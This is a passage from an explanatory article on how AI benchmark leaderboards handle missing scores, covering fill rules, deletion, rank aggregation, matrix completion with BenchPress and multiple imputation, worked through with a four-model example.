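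The half-blend would not necessarily correct a reversal like this one. In the invented example, suppose the cohort median on the image tests is 50. Max's missing scores are filled in as 65, halfway between 50 and its own mean of 80, and its overall average drops from 80 to 76.3. Plus has no gaps, so it stays at 81 and its lead grows. More generally, the half-blend lowers the average of any model that has gaps and whose own mean is above the cohort median. It would help Max overtake Plus only if Plus also had gaps and lost more from the new rule.

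So many scores moved even though the models had not changed and nobody had run a new test for the purpose. The old scores had therefore depended partly on how the site treated missing results. A reader who compared two models on the site the day before the change could have reached a different conclusion for that reason alone.

### Filling every gap by a fixed rule

The half-blend is one of several fixed fills, which put a number in an empty cell by a simple rule. The table below applies four of them to the example's raw scores. The own-mean fill gives the same result as the reported-only average.

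| Value given to a missing score | A | B | C | D | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (full scores) | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | A, B, C, D |
| Zero | 65 | 51.3 | 55 | 30 | A, C, B, D |
| Cohort median | 65 | 62.5 | 55 | 56.3 | A, B, D, C |
| Half-blend | 65 | 65.4 | 55 | 58.1 | B, A, D, C |
| Own mean | 65 | 68.3 | 55 | 60 | B, A, D, C |

None of the fills gives the correct order. They set B's missing score on Z to 0, 45, 56.7 and 68.3, while the hidden score is 35.

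**Zero** amounts to assuming that the model would have failed every question. That is far too low for D, which would have scored 45 on Y and 35 on Z. Adding up the available scores without adjusting for the gaps has the same effect, as Perley-Robertson and colleagues note. In their earlier work on risk checklists, average totals fell by roughly half as they deleted more items. Still, zero can be reasonable when a model cannot do the task at all. In a ranking of how well models handle images, for example, a text-only model should arguably get a zero. In the example, zero is also the only one of the four fills under which B would do better by publishing its 35.

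**Filling a gap with the cohort median** assumes that the model is typical of those with a score. A and C scored 50 and 40 on Z, so B is given the median of 45 and its average becomes 62.5. B now ranks below A again, but D still ranks above C. On Y, the stronger models A and B both scored 60, which makes the median 60. D is given that score, although it would have scored 45. Developers of weaker models may be especially likely to skip a hard test, and the median then comes from stronger models than the ones missing a score. Hiding a bad score also raises the median. If the developer had reported B's 35 on Z, the median would be 40 instead of 45, so hiding it raised the score given to both B and D.

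In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) similarly replace each missing result with the mean of the available results on that task. They wanted a small set of tasks that could predict how well versions of a spreadsheet agent would do on a full benchmark. They rejected averaging only each version's available results because this would score different versions on different sets of tasks.

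They acknowledge that their fill uses no information about the version with the gap. They treat it as a placeholder, not a prediction, because every version that lacks a given task gets the same value, which therefore can't help distinguish those versions. They also acknowledge that the fill dilutes the information in the real results, so tasks with many gaps count for too little in their predictions. On a leaderboard, the placeholder can also determine the order, because models with a gap are compared with models without one. In the example, filling with means instead of medians gives D an average of 55.4, which still puts it above C.

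**The half-blend** assumes that a model's missing score is halfway between a typical model's score on that test and the model's own average. This is sensible because a model that does well elsewhere will probably do better than most on the missing test too. But it causes trouble with raw scores here because B's own mean comes from easier tests. Halfway between 45 and 68.3 is 56.7, which is higher than any published score on Z. B's average becomes 65.4, just enough to keep it ahead of A.

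### Why percentiles change the result

BenchLM applied the half-blend to percentile scores rather than raw scores, so its method would not have produced the 65.4. A percentile score shows where a model ranks among the models that took the same test, so a 50 on a hard test can count as much as an 80 on an easy one. This removes much of the error from test difficulty before BenchLM fills in missing scores.

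To see the effect, define a model's percentile as the share of its tested rivals that it beats, counting a tie as half a win. On test W, the four models get 100, 66.7, 33.3 and 0. On test Z, only A and C have scores, so A gets 100 and C gets 0. The resulting averages are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported-only average of percentiles | 89.6 | 75.0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Half-blend on percentiles | 89.6 | 71.9 | 16.7 | 15.6 |

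Both give the correct order, although the half-blend leaves C only about one point ahead of D. Even the reported-only average works here, because D came last on both of the tests it took and no longer gains from their being easy.

Percentiles add another problem because they depend on which other models were tested. C comes last on Y and Z only because D, which would have scored lower than C on both, was not tested on them. With all 16 scores published, C's average percentile would be 41.7 instead of 16.7. On a real leaderboard, a model can look mediocre on a test because only strong models have results there, or look excellent on a test because most of the other models with results are weak.

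Percentiles also cannot recover a withheld result. With every score published, B's average percentile would be 62.5. After its developer withholds Z, the reported-only average gives B 75 and the half-blend gives it 71.9. B stays in second place because A is well ahead, but the extra points could have put B first if A's lead had been smaller.

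## Can models be compared only on the tests they share?

An analyst can avoid guessing missing scores by dropping every model, or every benchmark, that has a gap and averaging the scores in the complete table that remains. This is called listwise deletion.

In the four-model example, deleting models removes B and D and leaves A at 65 and C at 55. Both averages are correct, but half the models have disappeared from the ranking. Deleting benchmarks removes Y and Z instead and keeps all four models:

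| Model | True mean | Mean on W and X |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 72.5 |
| C | 55 | 65 |
| D | 50 | 60 |

Comparing the models only on shared tests puts them in the right order, which neither the reported-only average nor any of the fixed fills did on the raw scores. But it halves A's lead over B, from 5 points to 2.5. If X and Y had been the only shared tests, A and B would have tied at 65.

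### How little survives deletion

A few missing scores per test are enough to leave most models without a complete set. *Estimability before accuracy*, a simulation study of classroom tests, includes a case in which each student has a 15% chance of skipping each of 20 questions. A student's chance of answering all 20 is 0.85^20, or about 4%. In simulated classes of 40, fewer than two students on average answered every question, and in 17% of classes no one did.

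Public tables of AI scores are much emptier than that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the largest blocks without gaps in their filtered May 2026 matrix:

| Benchmarks in the block | Models | Scores in the block | Share of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 168 | 6.5% |
| 7 | 11 | 77 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 2.7% |
| 13 | 6 | 78 | 3.0% |

If models are compared only on tests they all share, a comparison on four benchmarks covers half of the 84 models, and a comparison on 13 benchmarks covers six. Either comparison discards more than 93% of the available scores.

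The blocks would be even smaller if the gaps fell at random. With 23.3% of cells filled at random, it would be very unlikely for any four benchmarks to have even ten models in common. The actual blocks are larger because developers concentrate on the same popular benchmarks, so those are the tests left in the comparison.

An organisation that runs every test itself doesn't have to drop models or tests to make the results comparable, but someone has to keep paying for the testing. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, so newer models have no HELM results to compare.

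Another objection to listwise deletion, and the usual one in statistics textbooks, is that the remaining cases may be unusual. *To what degree does the missing-data technique influence the estimated growth* quotes Wothke's summary that deletion gives "very precise estimates of exactly the wrong parameter". In the classroom simulation, when gaps were related to ability or to the answers themselves, the students with complete answers were on average 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations more able than the whole population.

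This matters less if the aim is only to rank the remaining models, because A's 65 and C's 55 are correct whichever other models are in the table. It matters more for anything calculated across models, such as the difficulty of a test. With only A and C left, the average score on Z is 45, while the average of all four models' true scores is 40.

Deleting models also has an advantage if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing which scores each developer reported. A developer then can't raise its model's average by withholding a score, because the model drops out of the ranking. B's developer might still prefer to have B left out than to publish its score of 35.

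### Why shared tests can still favour one model

When two models take the same tests, the difficulty of those tests cancels out of the comparison. Under the rule that generated the example:

difference in averages = difference in ability + difference in average residual on the shared tests

The offsets cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the shared tests are easy or hard. This corrects the error that put D ahead of C in the reported-only average. The residuals remain, however. B's residuals are 0 on W and +5 on X, and their average of +2.5 reduces A's lead by the same amount. On X and Y, B's residuals average +5, which removes the whole lead.

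In this case, deletion would have removed Z even if B's developer had published B's score of 35, because D has no score on Z either. To see the effect of withholding alone, suppose that D's developer had run and published every test. B's missing score on Z would then be the only gap, and the shared tests would be W, X and Y. A would average 70 and B 68.3, so A would lead by 1.7 points instead of 5. The whole error would then come from the decision to withhold Z.

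That decision also deletes A's 50 and C's 40, although their developers published those scores. Under deletion by benchmark, any developer in the comparison can remove a test for everyone by not reporting it. As with reported-only averages, the errors roughly cancel out unless developers skip the tests their own models did badly on. Each omission then favours that developer's own model, and a model whose developer published everything falls behind.

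### Comparing two models at a time

Requiring every model to share the same tests wastes a lot of data. Pairwise deletion compares each pair on all the tests that those two models share, even if nobody else took them. The comparison of Qwen3.7 Max and Plus on their 32 shared benchmarks was of this kind. In the four-model example, the results are:

| Pair | Shared tests | Lead on shared tests | True lead |
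|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | W, X, Y | 1.7 | 5 |
| A over C | W, X, Y, Z | 10 | 10 |
| A over D | W, X | 15 | 15 |
| B over C | W, X, Y | 8.3 | 5 |
| B over D | W, X | 12.5 | 10 |
| C over D | W, X | 5 | 5 |

The better model wins every comparison, but all three leads involving B are too favourable to B. The leads are also inconsistent with one another. B beats C by 8.3 and C beats D by 5, which suggests that B should beat D by 13.3, but the direct comparison gives 12.5. *Missing data in bioarchaeology II* describes the same problem in research on skeletons, where each analysis uses a slightly different sample and the results may therefore be inconsistent.

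The inconsistency can be bad enough to make a ranking impossible. Suppose three models, P, Q and R, have each taken two of three tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | – | 50 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | – |
| R | – | 50 | 60 |

Suppose model P beats Q by 10 points on the one test they share, Q beats R by 10 on another, and R beats P by 10 on a third. Whichever model we rank first, another has beaten it. If every model had taken all three tests, comparing their averages could not produce this cycle, because each model would have a single average over the same tests.

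It can happen in a complete table if the analyst counts wins instead of averaging scores. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a case in HELM's results for Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

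Higher accuracy is better, while lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search through different sets of three metrics found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, more accurate models are often slower. Cycles are probably rarer among tests of ability, where a model that is strong on one test tends to be strong on the others.

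### Averaging over every possible ranking

Some methods avoid cycles by giving each model a total score based on its rank on each test. The best known is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781. On each test, a model gets one point for every rival it beats, and the model with the most points comes first. Gordienko and colleagues note that the Borda count ranks models in the same order as the mean win rate, a common leaderboard rule.

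A Borda count needs a full ranking on every test. Himmi and colleagues handle missing results by considering every full ranking that keeps the tested models in their observed order. Suppose two models took a test and a third did not. The third could rank above both, between them or below both, so there are three compatible rankings, which the method treats as equally likely. The untested model therefore ranks above the winner in one of the three and above the loser in two.

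For each test and each pair of models, the method works out how often the first model beats the second across all the compatible rankings:

- If both models took the test, the answer is 1 or 0, depending on who won.
- If neither took it, the answer is 1/2.
- If only one took it and came in position r among k tested models, the untested model beats it in r ÷ (k + 1) of the rankings. There are k + 1 places where the untested model could go, all equally likely, and r of them are above the tested one.

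These formulas remove the need to list every compatible ranking, of which there are about 670 billion when ten of 20 models are untested. The last step adds up each model's shares over all rivals and tests.

Here are the points for the four-model example, counting a tie as half a win:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Y (D missing) | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
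| Z (B and D missing) | 2.33 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Total | 9.96 | 8.13 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Total if all 16 scores were public | 11 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

A and B are in the right order, but D ranks just above C even though it didn't beat any model on any test. All of D's points come from the two tests it wasn't run on.

This happens because an untested model gets credit for beating half of its rivals, here 1.5 out of 3. That puts every untested model in the middle of the ranking, much as filling the gap with the cohort median does, even though the method fills in no score. Any model that would have finished in the bottom half benefits. B gets 1.5 points on Z by withholding its score of 35, when publishing it would have earned only 0.25.

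An example in the appendix to the paper by Himmi and colleagues shows a benefit and a drawback of their method. They took ten systems and four groups of tasks from XTREME, a collection of language tests, and deleted 18 of the 40 scores. The reported-only average ranked M7 first based on one score, 92.6, from a group of tasks on which every system scored high. Their method ranked M0 first, which looks like a clear improvement because M0 had three scores, each the highest in its group. But it also ranked M5 sixth, ahead of M4, M8 and M9, although M5 had no scores.

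Like percentiles, Borda counts depend on which other models are included. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on a history test by accuracy, time and length, then added Llama-2. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, but adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which had previously ranked below it. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result in voting theory, implies that any rule for combining rankings will sometimes produce cycles or such reversals, unless it gives up some other basic requirement, such as not letting one test decide everything.

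### Leaving untested models out of the calculation

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) pools individual questions from many benchmarks. Each question gives a ranking of only the models that answered it. A statistical model then combines these partial rankings without filling in the missing models.

The statistical model, Plackett–Luce, gives each AI model a positive number for its strength. The chance that an AI model comes first on a question is its strength divided by the total strength of all the models tested on it. The same calculation without the winner gives each remaining model's chance of coming second, and so on down the ranking.

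Suppose three models have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. The chance that they finish in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or 1/3. If the second model didn't answer the question, its strength drops out of the sum, and the first has a 3/4 chance of beating the third. With only two models, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses. Fitting means finding the strengths that make all the observed rankings most probable.

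D therefore gains nothing by skipping tests, because the only evidence about it is that it came last on W and X. A Plackett–Luce fit puts the four models in the right order. In an example this small, the estimated strengths would not settle on finite values, because D never beats another model and the fit keeps improving as D's strength falls towards zero. This problem usually disappears with thousands of questions, since even weak models win sometimes.

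A developer can still help its model by withholding a bad result. Z is the only test on which C beat B, so hiding B's result on Z leaves B with a perfect record against C. Plackett–Luce also assumes each model has a single strength that applies to every question. If a model is unusually good at coding and its developer publishes mostly coding results, the method counts those wins as evidence of general strength.

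Ghosh and colleagues checked the method on four collections of results, two for language models and two for models that also accept images. They measured its agreement with the ranking by average score, using Kendall's τ:

| Collection | Plackett–Luce | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| VHELM (images) | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| LMMs-Eval (images) | 0.64 | 0.08 |

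Plackett–Luce agreed better with the averages in every collection, particularly in the two image collections, which have more gaps and more varied metrics. It isn't clear that this makes it more accurate there, because averages are a questionable standard when the tables have gaps. Ghosh and colleagues call using them suboptimal, though they had no better standard for real data. The Borda count in the comparison also doesn't appear to use Himmi and colleagues' rule for gaps.

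Plackett–Luce also has a theoretical drawback. It can produce a ranking that contradicts the pairwise results even when they contain no cycle, as when one model beats a second and both beat a third.

### How the researchers removed the scores

Ghosh and colleagues claim that ONEBench's rankings remain accurate with over 95% of the measurements missing. They tested this in two ways: removing whole questions at random, and keeping every question but removing the results of some randomly chosen models on each. They increased the missing share in steps from 0% to 99%, and the rankings stayed close to the original until about 95% was missing.

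Himmi and colleagues also chose which results to remove at random. They did this in the experiments on task scores described earlier and in others that used results for individual questions, where they removed all of a system's results on a given task. They then compared each method's ranking with the same method's ranking of the full data. This measures how stable a method is, but a stable method can still be wrong. For example, a rule that ranked systems alphabetically would produce the same order with or without the missing results.

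The chance of removing a result did not depend on its score in any of these experiments. They therefore test only data missing completely at random, and can't show how well either method works when results are reported selectively.

The 95% figure also refers to individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. If 10,000 questions cover ten subjects and a model loses 95% of its results at random, about 500 remain, including some from every subject. A developer who withholds a benchmark removes all of its questions, which are perhaps the only ones on that subject. Release announcements also rarely include results for individual questions, so for most of the public matrix, ONEBench would have only a few dozen benchmark scores per model to combine.

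*Balance of Benchmarks* tested more realistic gaps, but its methods fit a curve to each benchmark instead of using Borda counts or Plackett–Luce. It copied the pattern of gaps in developers' published scores onto a nearly complete table of 30 older models and 143 language tasks. The correlation between models' estimated ability and their results on tasks left out of the calculation fell from 0.23 to 0.08. The gaps came from other models' reports, so they did not depend on the scores they removed. Real reporting patterns can therefore make ability estimates much less predictive even when no one withholds bad results, partly because they leave so few scores.

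Gaps that depend on performance don't always make a ranking wrong. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, studied gaps that depend on a competitor's position but not on its identity. Suppose three models have Plackett–Luce strengths of 14, 5 and 1, and every test publishes only its top two. The strongest model beats the weakest 93% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time in the published results that include both, because the weakest model appears only when it has done unusually well. The published win rate is much too low, but it is still above half, so the order is correct.

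They proved that this holds more generally when the data follow Plackett–Luce and each observation is a contest between two positions. With enough observations, certain methods recover the true order, including Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals each competitor beats in a majority of their contests. Most of the other methods they simulated, including Borda and Bradley–Terry, also did well.

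The result depends on the same rule applying to everyone. If one developer publishes only its wins while another publishes everything, which results are missing depends on whose model it is. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a competitor's result stays in the data only when it finishes last. That competitor then looks terrible however good it is, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

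When results are missing unevenly, weighting can sometimes correct for it. In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) study head-to-head comparisons like those on Chatbot Arena, where popular models are compared far more often than others. They give more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to take place, so that frequent pairings don't dominate. An arena's operators can estimate how likely each pairing was because they choose the pairs. Outsiders have no similar information about how likely B's developer was to publish a score of 35.

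## Can missing scores be predicted from reported ones?

Imputation means filling an empty cell with an estimated score. Using a fixed value is a crude way to do this. A better estimate starts with other models' scores on the missing test, then adjusts for how much stronger or weaker the model with the missing score is than those models.

In the four-model example, B has no published score on Z. A and C do, and they average 45. On W, X and Y, which all three models took, A and C average 65 and B averages 68.3. B therefore runs 3.3 points above them, and the prediction for Z is 45 + 3.3 = 48.3. The same steps give predictions for D:

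| Model | Predicted scores | True scores | Average with predictions | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Z: 48.3 | Z: 35 | 63.3 | 60 |
| D | Y: 45.8, Z: 35 | Y: 45, Z: 35 | 50.2 | 50 |

A and C have no missing scores, so they keep their averages of 65 and 55. The resulting order is A, B, C, D, which is correct. None of the fixed fills produced the correct order on the raw scores.

D's predictions are almost perfect because D has no residuals.

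B's average is still 3.3 points too high. The prediction removes the 5 points that test difficulty added to B's reported-only average, but none of the 3.3 points that came from residuals. The predicted score on Z is 13.3 points too high. Ten of those points come from the weakness that B's developer hid, and the other 3.3 from B's unusually good results on X and Y, which make it look stronger than it is.

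With a larger table, an analyst would usually jointly estimate one level for each model and one for each test, choosing the levels that best fit all the published scores. In the example, a least-squares fit of this kind also predicts 48.3 for B.

### Giving each model more than one number

This additive prediction describes each model by a single level, so it cannot represent B being good at X and Y but bad at Z. Low-rank matrix completion corrects for such patterns by giving each model and each test an extra number. The correction to a model's predicted score on a test is the product of their two numbers. A full set of these numbers, one for each model and each test, is called a factor, and the rank is the number of factors.

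One factor is enough for the example. If the tests have the numbers 0, 1, 1 and −2, and B has the number 5, multiplying each test's number by B's gives corrections of 0, +5, +5 and −10, which are exactly B's residuals. The other models have the number 0 and need no correction.

But the analyst has to estimate these numbers from published scores, and the public table doesn't show that models good at X and Y tend to be bad at Z. Suppose a fifth model, E, has a milder form of the same pattern, with residuals of 0, +3, +3 and −6, and its developer publishes all four scores. Fitting one factor to the larger table then correctly predicts B's score of 35 on Z. If E's developer also withholds Z, the prediction is wrong again. Matrix completion can therefore reveal an unreported weakness only if some developers publish scores that show the same weakness in their own models.

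### How BenchPress works

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program called BenchPress to fill their public score matrix in this way. It has four steps:

1. **Transform the scores.** BenchPress replaces each percentage score s with its logit, log(s ÷ (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 50 to 55 adds 0.20 on this scale, while going from 90 to 95 adds 0.75. Chess-style ratings stay as they are.
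2. **Standardise each test.** It subtracts the average of the available scores on the test and divides by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the tested models' average, whether the test is easy or hard.
3. **Fit the pattern.** The prediction for a cell is an overall level, plus an offset for the model, plus an offset for the test, plus a correction from two factors.
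4. **Reverse the first two steps**, so that the prediction is an ordinary score again.

If the average score on an easy test is 95 and a model usually scores 10 points above average, adding those points to the average predicts an impossible score of 105. Making the prediction on the logit scale prevents this, because the predicted score can approach 100 but never pass it.

Standardising sets every test's average to zero, so the test offsets in the third step are also zero. The model's offset is its average standardised score, and the two factors describe how its scores on individual tests differ from that average.

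Fitting the factors is awkward because the models' numbers and the tests' numbers are both unknown. If the tests' numbers were known, an ordinary regression on each model's available scores would give that model's numbers, and vice versa. BenchPress starts with random numbers and alternates between the two regressions, a method called alternating least squares. A penalty on large numbers keeps a model with few scores from getting extreme numbers. BenchPress repeats the fit from ten random starts and averages the results.

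Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this recipe after trying 84 combinations of a transformation and a prediction method. Some methods based on regressions between pairs of tests or pairs of models were about as accurate, but they left roughly a fifth of the cells without a prediction.

### Why two factors are enough

Adding factors always fits the published scores more closely, but the extra factors may fit noise. To choose the number of factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and tried different numbers when predicting them with Soft-Impute, an older completion method. The error was lowest with two factors. On the logit scale, two was still best when they removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted each one without using the other 16.

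Results are similar in the blocks with no missing scores, where two factors account for 91% to 98% of the variation among models. The small size of the blocks weakens this evidence. For example, the block with 13 benchmarks has only six models, so five factors would explain all the variation among them.

The leading factor in the completed table is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The other factor separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search by agents.

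Two components aren't enough for every table of scores. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted how many were needed to explain 90% of the variation in three other tables. MMLU's 57 subjects needed 2, a set of tests of text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, needed 6, and 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards needed 8. BenchPress's table probably has more than two real dimensions, but it has too few scores to estimate the rest. BenchPress also keeps a separate offset for each model, so it describes each model with three numbers.

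### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress in several ways. The errors below are medians, so half of the errors were smaller.

| Scores to predict | Scores available for the prediction | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each model's scores, hidden at random | The model's other scores and all other models | 4.6 |
| Each model's published scores | Its scores on five chosen tests and all other models | 3.93 |
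| Scores of 27 models, each treated as new | Five of its scores, chosen at random, and older models only | 4.83 |

BenchPress's error of 4.6 points is clearly lower than that of simpler methods. Predicting the test's average for every model gives an error of about 10 points. A version of the additive prediction, which adjusts that average by how far the model usually scores above or below average, gives an error of about 8. On the August 2026 update of the table, BenchPress's error was 4.43 points.

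However, BenchPress's advantage over predicting each test's median score depends largely on the table. On the table rebuilt from HELM, BenchPress's error was 2.9 points and the median's was 4.1. On the table from Every Eval Ever, the errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points.

The other two figures in the table make the method look slightly better than it is because they count the scores given to BenchPress as predictions with zero error. This effect grows with the number of given scores. With ten given scores per model, the median error for the 27 models falls to 2.57 points. One of these models, Grok 3 Beta, has only 21 published scores, and its median error falls to 0.5 points. Ten of its 21 errors are zero by definition, so its median is the smallest of the 11 real errors.

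The five tests that gave the error of 3.93 were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (a programming contest site), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them because they worked best on this table, so they might work less well on another. A set of five cheaper tests gave an error of 4.55.

Predictions can also be good enough to rank models even when they are several points off. When two models' true scores on a test differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all untied pairs, it did so 83.8% of the time. The top of a ranking is harder to predict. The predicted top tenth of models on a test contained 72% of the true top tenth.

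A median also doesn't show how large the worst misses are. The intervals around BenchPress's predictions have to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the hidden scores. An interval of that width around B's predicted 48.3 would run from about 35 to 62, so it would barely include the true score of 35.

The program can partly identify which of its predictions are reliable. The fifth of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points. Predictions were more accurate for tests that many models had taken and that resembled another test in the table, and for models that had many scores and resembled other models. People may most want to know how a new kind of model would score on a new kind of test, where none of these conditions hold.

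Smola got much less encouraging results on an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola used a simpler linear predictor and tried seven ways of choosing five tests to predict the rest from. The best explained 12% of the variation in other models' remaining scores, and some were worse than guessing each test's average. On the complete MMLU table, five subjects explained about 92% of the variation in the rest. Smola attributes the poor predictions to the BenchPress table's missing scores, because too few models have taken the same tests to estimate how the tests are related.

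The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Smola's measure is based on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can make it much worse, but they have little effect on a median. Smola's models also often had scores on only some of the five tests. Still, large errors matter to anyone who plans to publish a predicted score for one particular model, and a median doesn't show how large they can be.

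BenchPress makes its predictions from a public table that mixes developers' own results with outside ones, obtained with different prompts and settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore describe its output as the scores one would expect from the public table, not the scores a controlled test would find. If developers tend to publish scores from favourable settings, the predictions will be favourable too.

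### Hidden scores are not withheld scores

Checking a prediction requires knowing the true score, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid only scores that somebody had published. Their results therefore measure how well BenchPress predicts reported scores. Its accuracy may be quite different for scores that a developer chose not to report.

This check can be badly misleading, as the four-model example shows. Suppose an analyst tests the additive prediction on Z by hiding the published scores one at a time. When A's score is hidden, adding A's ten-point lead over C on the other tests to C's 40 correctly predicts 50. When C's score is hidden, subtracting that lead from A's 50 correctly predicts 40. The analyst therefore measures zero error on Z, but then predicts 48.3 for B, which is 13.3 points too high.

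When developers withhold disappointing scores, nearly all the predictions of those scores are too high, so more data would not necessarily correct them. The same is true of averages that use only reported scores. Withholding also tends to raise the average of the remaining scores on a benchmark, which raises the predictions further.

The size of the problem for AI benchmarks is unknown, but researchers have measured it on other data by deleting values themselves. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, used 12 ordinary datasets on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. They deleted values under three rules and filled the gaps with several methods, including Soft-Impute and their own neural network, MatrixFormer. The errors are in standard deviations:

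| Which values they deleted | Soft-Impute | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ones that depended on other, visible values | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Ones that depended on the deleted value itself | 2.19 | 1.54 |

The three rules correspond to data missing completely at random, missing at random and missing not at random. Soft-Impute's error tripled from the first rule to the third. MatrixFormer's error more than doubled, but it did better than Soft-Impute, perhaps because its training included artificial tables in which gaps depended on the values.

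The same increase may not occur in benchmark tables. Saha and colleagues made deletion depend on whether a value was high or low, while a developer may care more about whether a score is disappointing for that model. A disappointing score from a strong model is harder to predict than a low score from a weak model, whose other scores are also low, so selective reporting could make predictions worse for the same number of gaps. The effect could also be much smaller if developers rarely hide scores.

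### Models stronger than any in the table

Readers of leaderboards care most about new models, which are often better than every earlier model. When they are, predicting their missing scores requires extrapolating beyond the range of the data.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to only 50 of that benchmark's questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results from at least 84 models.

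They first split the models at random, so that the methods learned from three quarters of the models and predicted the rest. They then made the methods learn from the weaker half of the models and predict the strongest 30%. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for five of the methods:

| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
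| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of questions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On the random split, nearly all the methods beat the plain average, and the best had 42% less error. On stronger models, only one of the other ten methods beat the plain average. Low-rank completion's error rose from 3.7 points on the random split to 14.9 on stronger models, about three times that of the plain average. The methods depend on the new model resembling the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues found larger errors for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of the old models.

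The exception, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), predicts how the model would do on all the questions, compares those predictions with the model's real answers on the 50 questions it answered, and corrects the estimate by the difference. If the predictions are 8 points too low on those 50 questions, they are probably about 8 points too low on the others. The gain over the plain average was small for stronger models, about 13%, but AIPW was better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

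These results concern predicting questions within a benchmark, while BenchPress predicts scores on whole benchmarks from scores on others, so they suggest a possible weakness in BenchPress but don't test for it. The test on 27 new models is more direct evidence, and it showed no such collapse. Even for GPT-5, which ranked first in Epoch AI's index when it came out, BenchPress's median error was 4.7 points given five scores, about the same as for the other models. But given only one score, the error for GPT-5 was 14.0 points, compared with a typical 9.2.

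But that test was also easier than Zhang and colleagues' test. Many of the 27 models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, were well behind the best models of their time, so the table already contained stronger ones. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models from three scores each, their predictions were worse if they used only the oldest third of the table than if they used only the middle third.

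The remedy that worked for Zhang and colleagues cannot be used on a public score matrix, because developers do not choose at random which benchmarks to publish. Both AIPW and the plain average need the 50 questions to be chosen at random, so that they fairly represent the rest. B's score on Z is missing because B did badly on it, so the prediction errors on W, X and Y are no guide to the error on Z.

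### Filling each gap several times

If an analyst fills B's empty cell with the predicted 48.3, B's average becomes 63.3, less than two points behind A's 65, but the completed table doesn't show that B's average rests partly on a guess. Filling each gap with a single predicted value also usually makes correlations between tests look too strong, because real scores scatter around the general pattern while predicted ones lie exactly on it.

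Donald Rubin, who devised the three categories of missing data, proposed a remedy in the 1970s called multiple imputation. The analyst makes several copies of the table and fills each gap in each copy with a separate random draw from the range of plausible scores. The analyst then ranks the models in each copy and checks how much the rankings vary.

For B, the draws should centre on 48.3. If the 90% interval is 27 points wide, as for BenchPress, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 8.2 points. Five draws might look like this:

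| Draw for B on Z | B's average | First place |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 60.8 | A |
| 45 | 62.5 | A |
| 47 | 63.0 | A |
| 53 | 64.5 | A |
| 58 | 65.8 | B |

The five averages have a mean of 63.3, the same as with the single fill, but B comes first in one of the five copies. With many more draws, B would come first about 21% of the time. An accurate leaderboard would therefore give A about a 79% probability of being ahead, instead of simply ranking it first as the single fill does.

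Rubin also gave a rule for combining the results into one margin of error:

total variance = average variance within a copy + (1 + 1/m) × variance between copies

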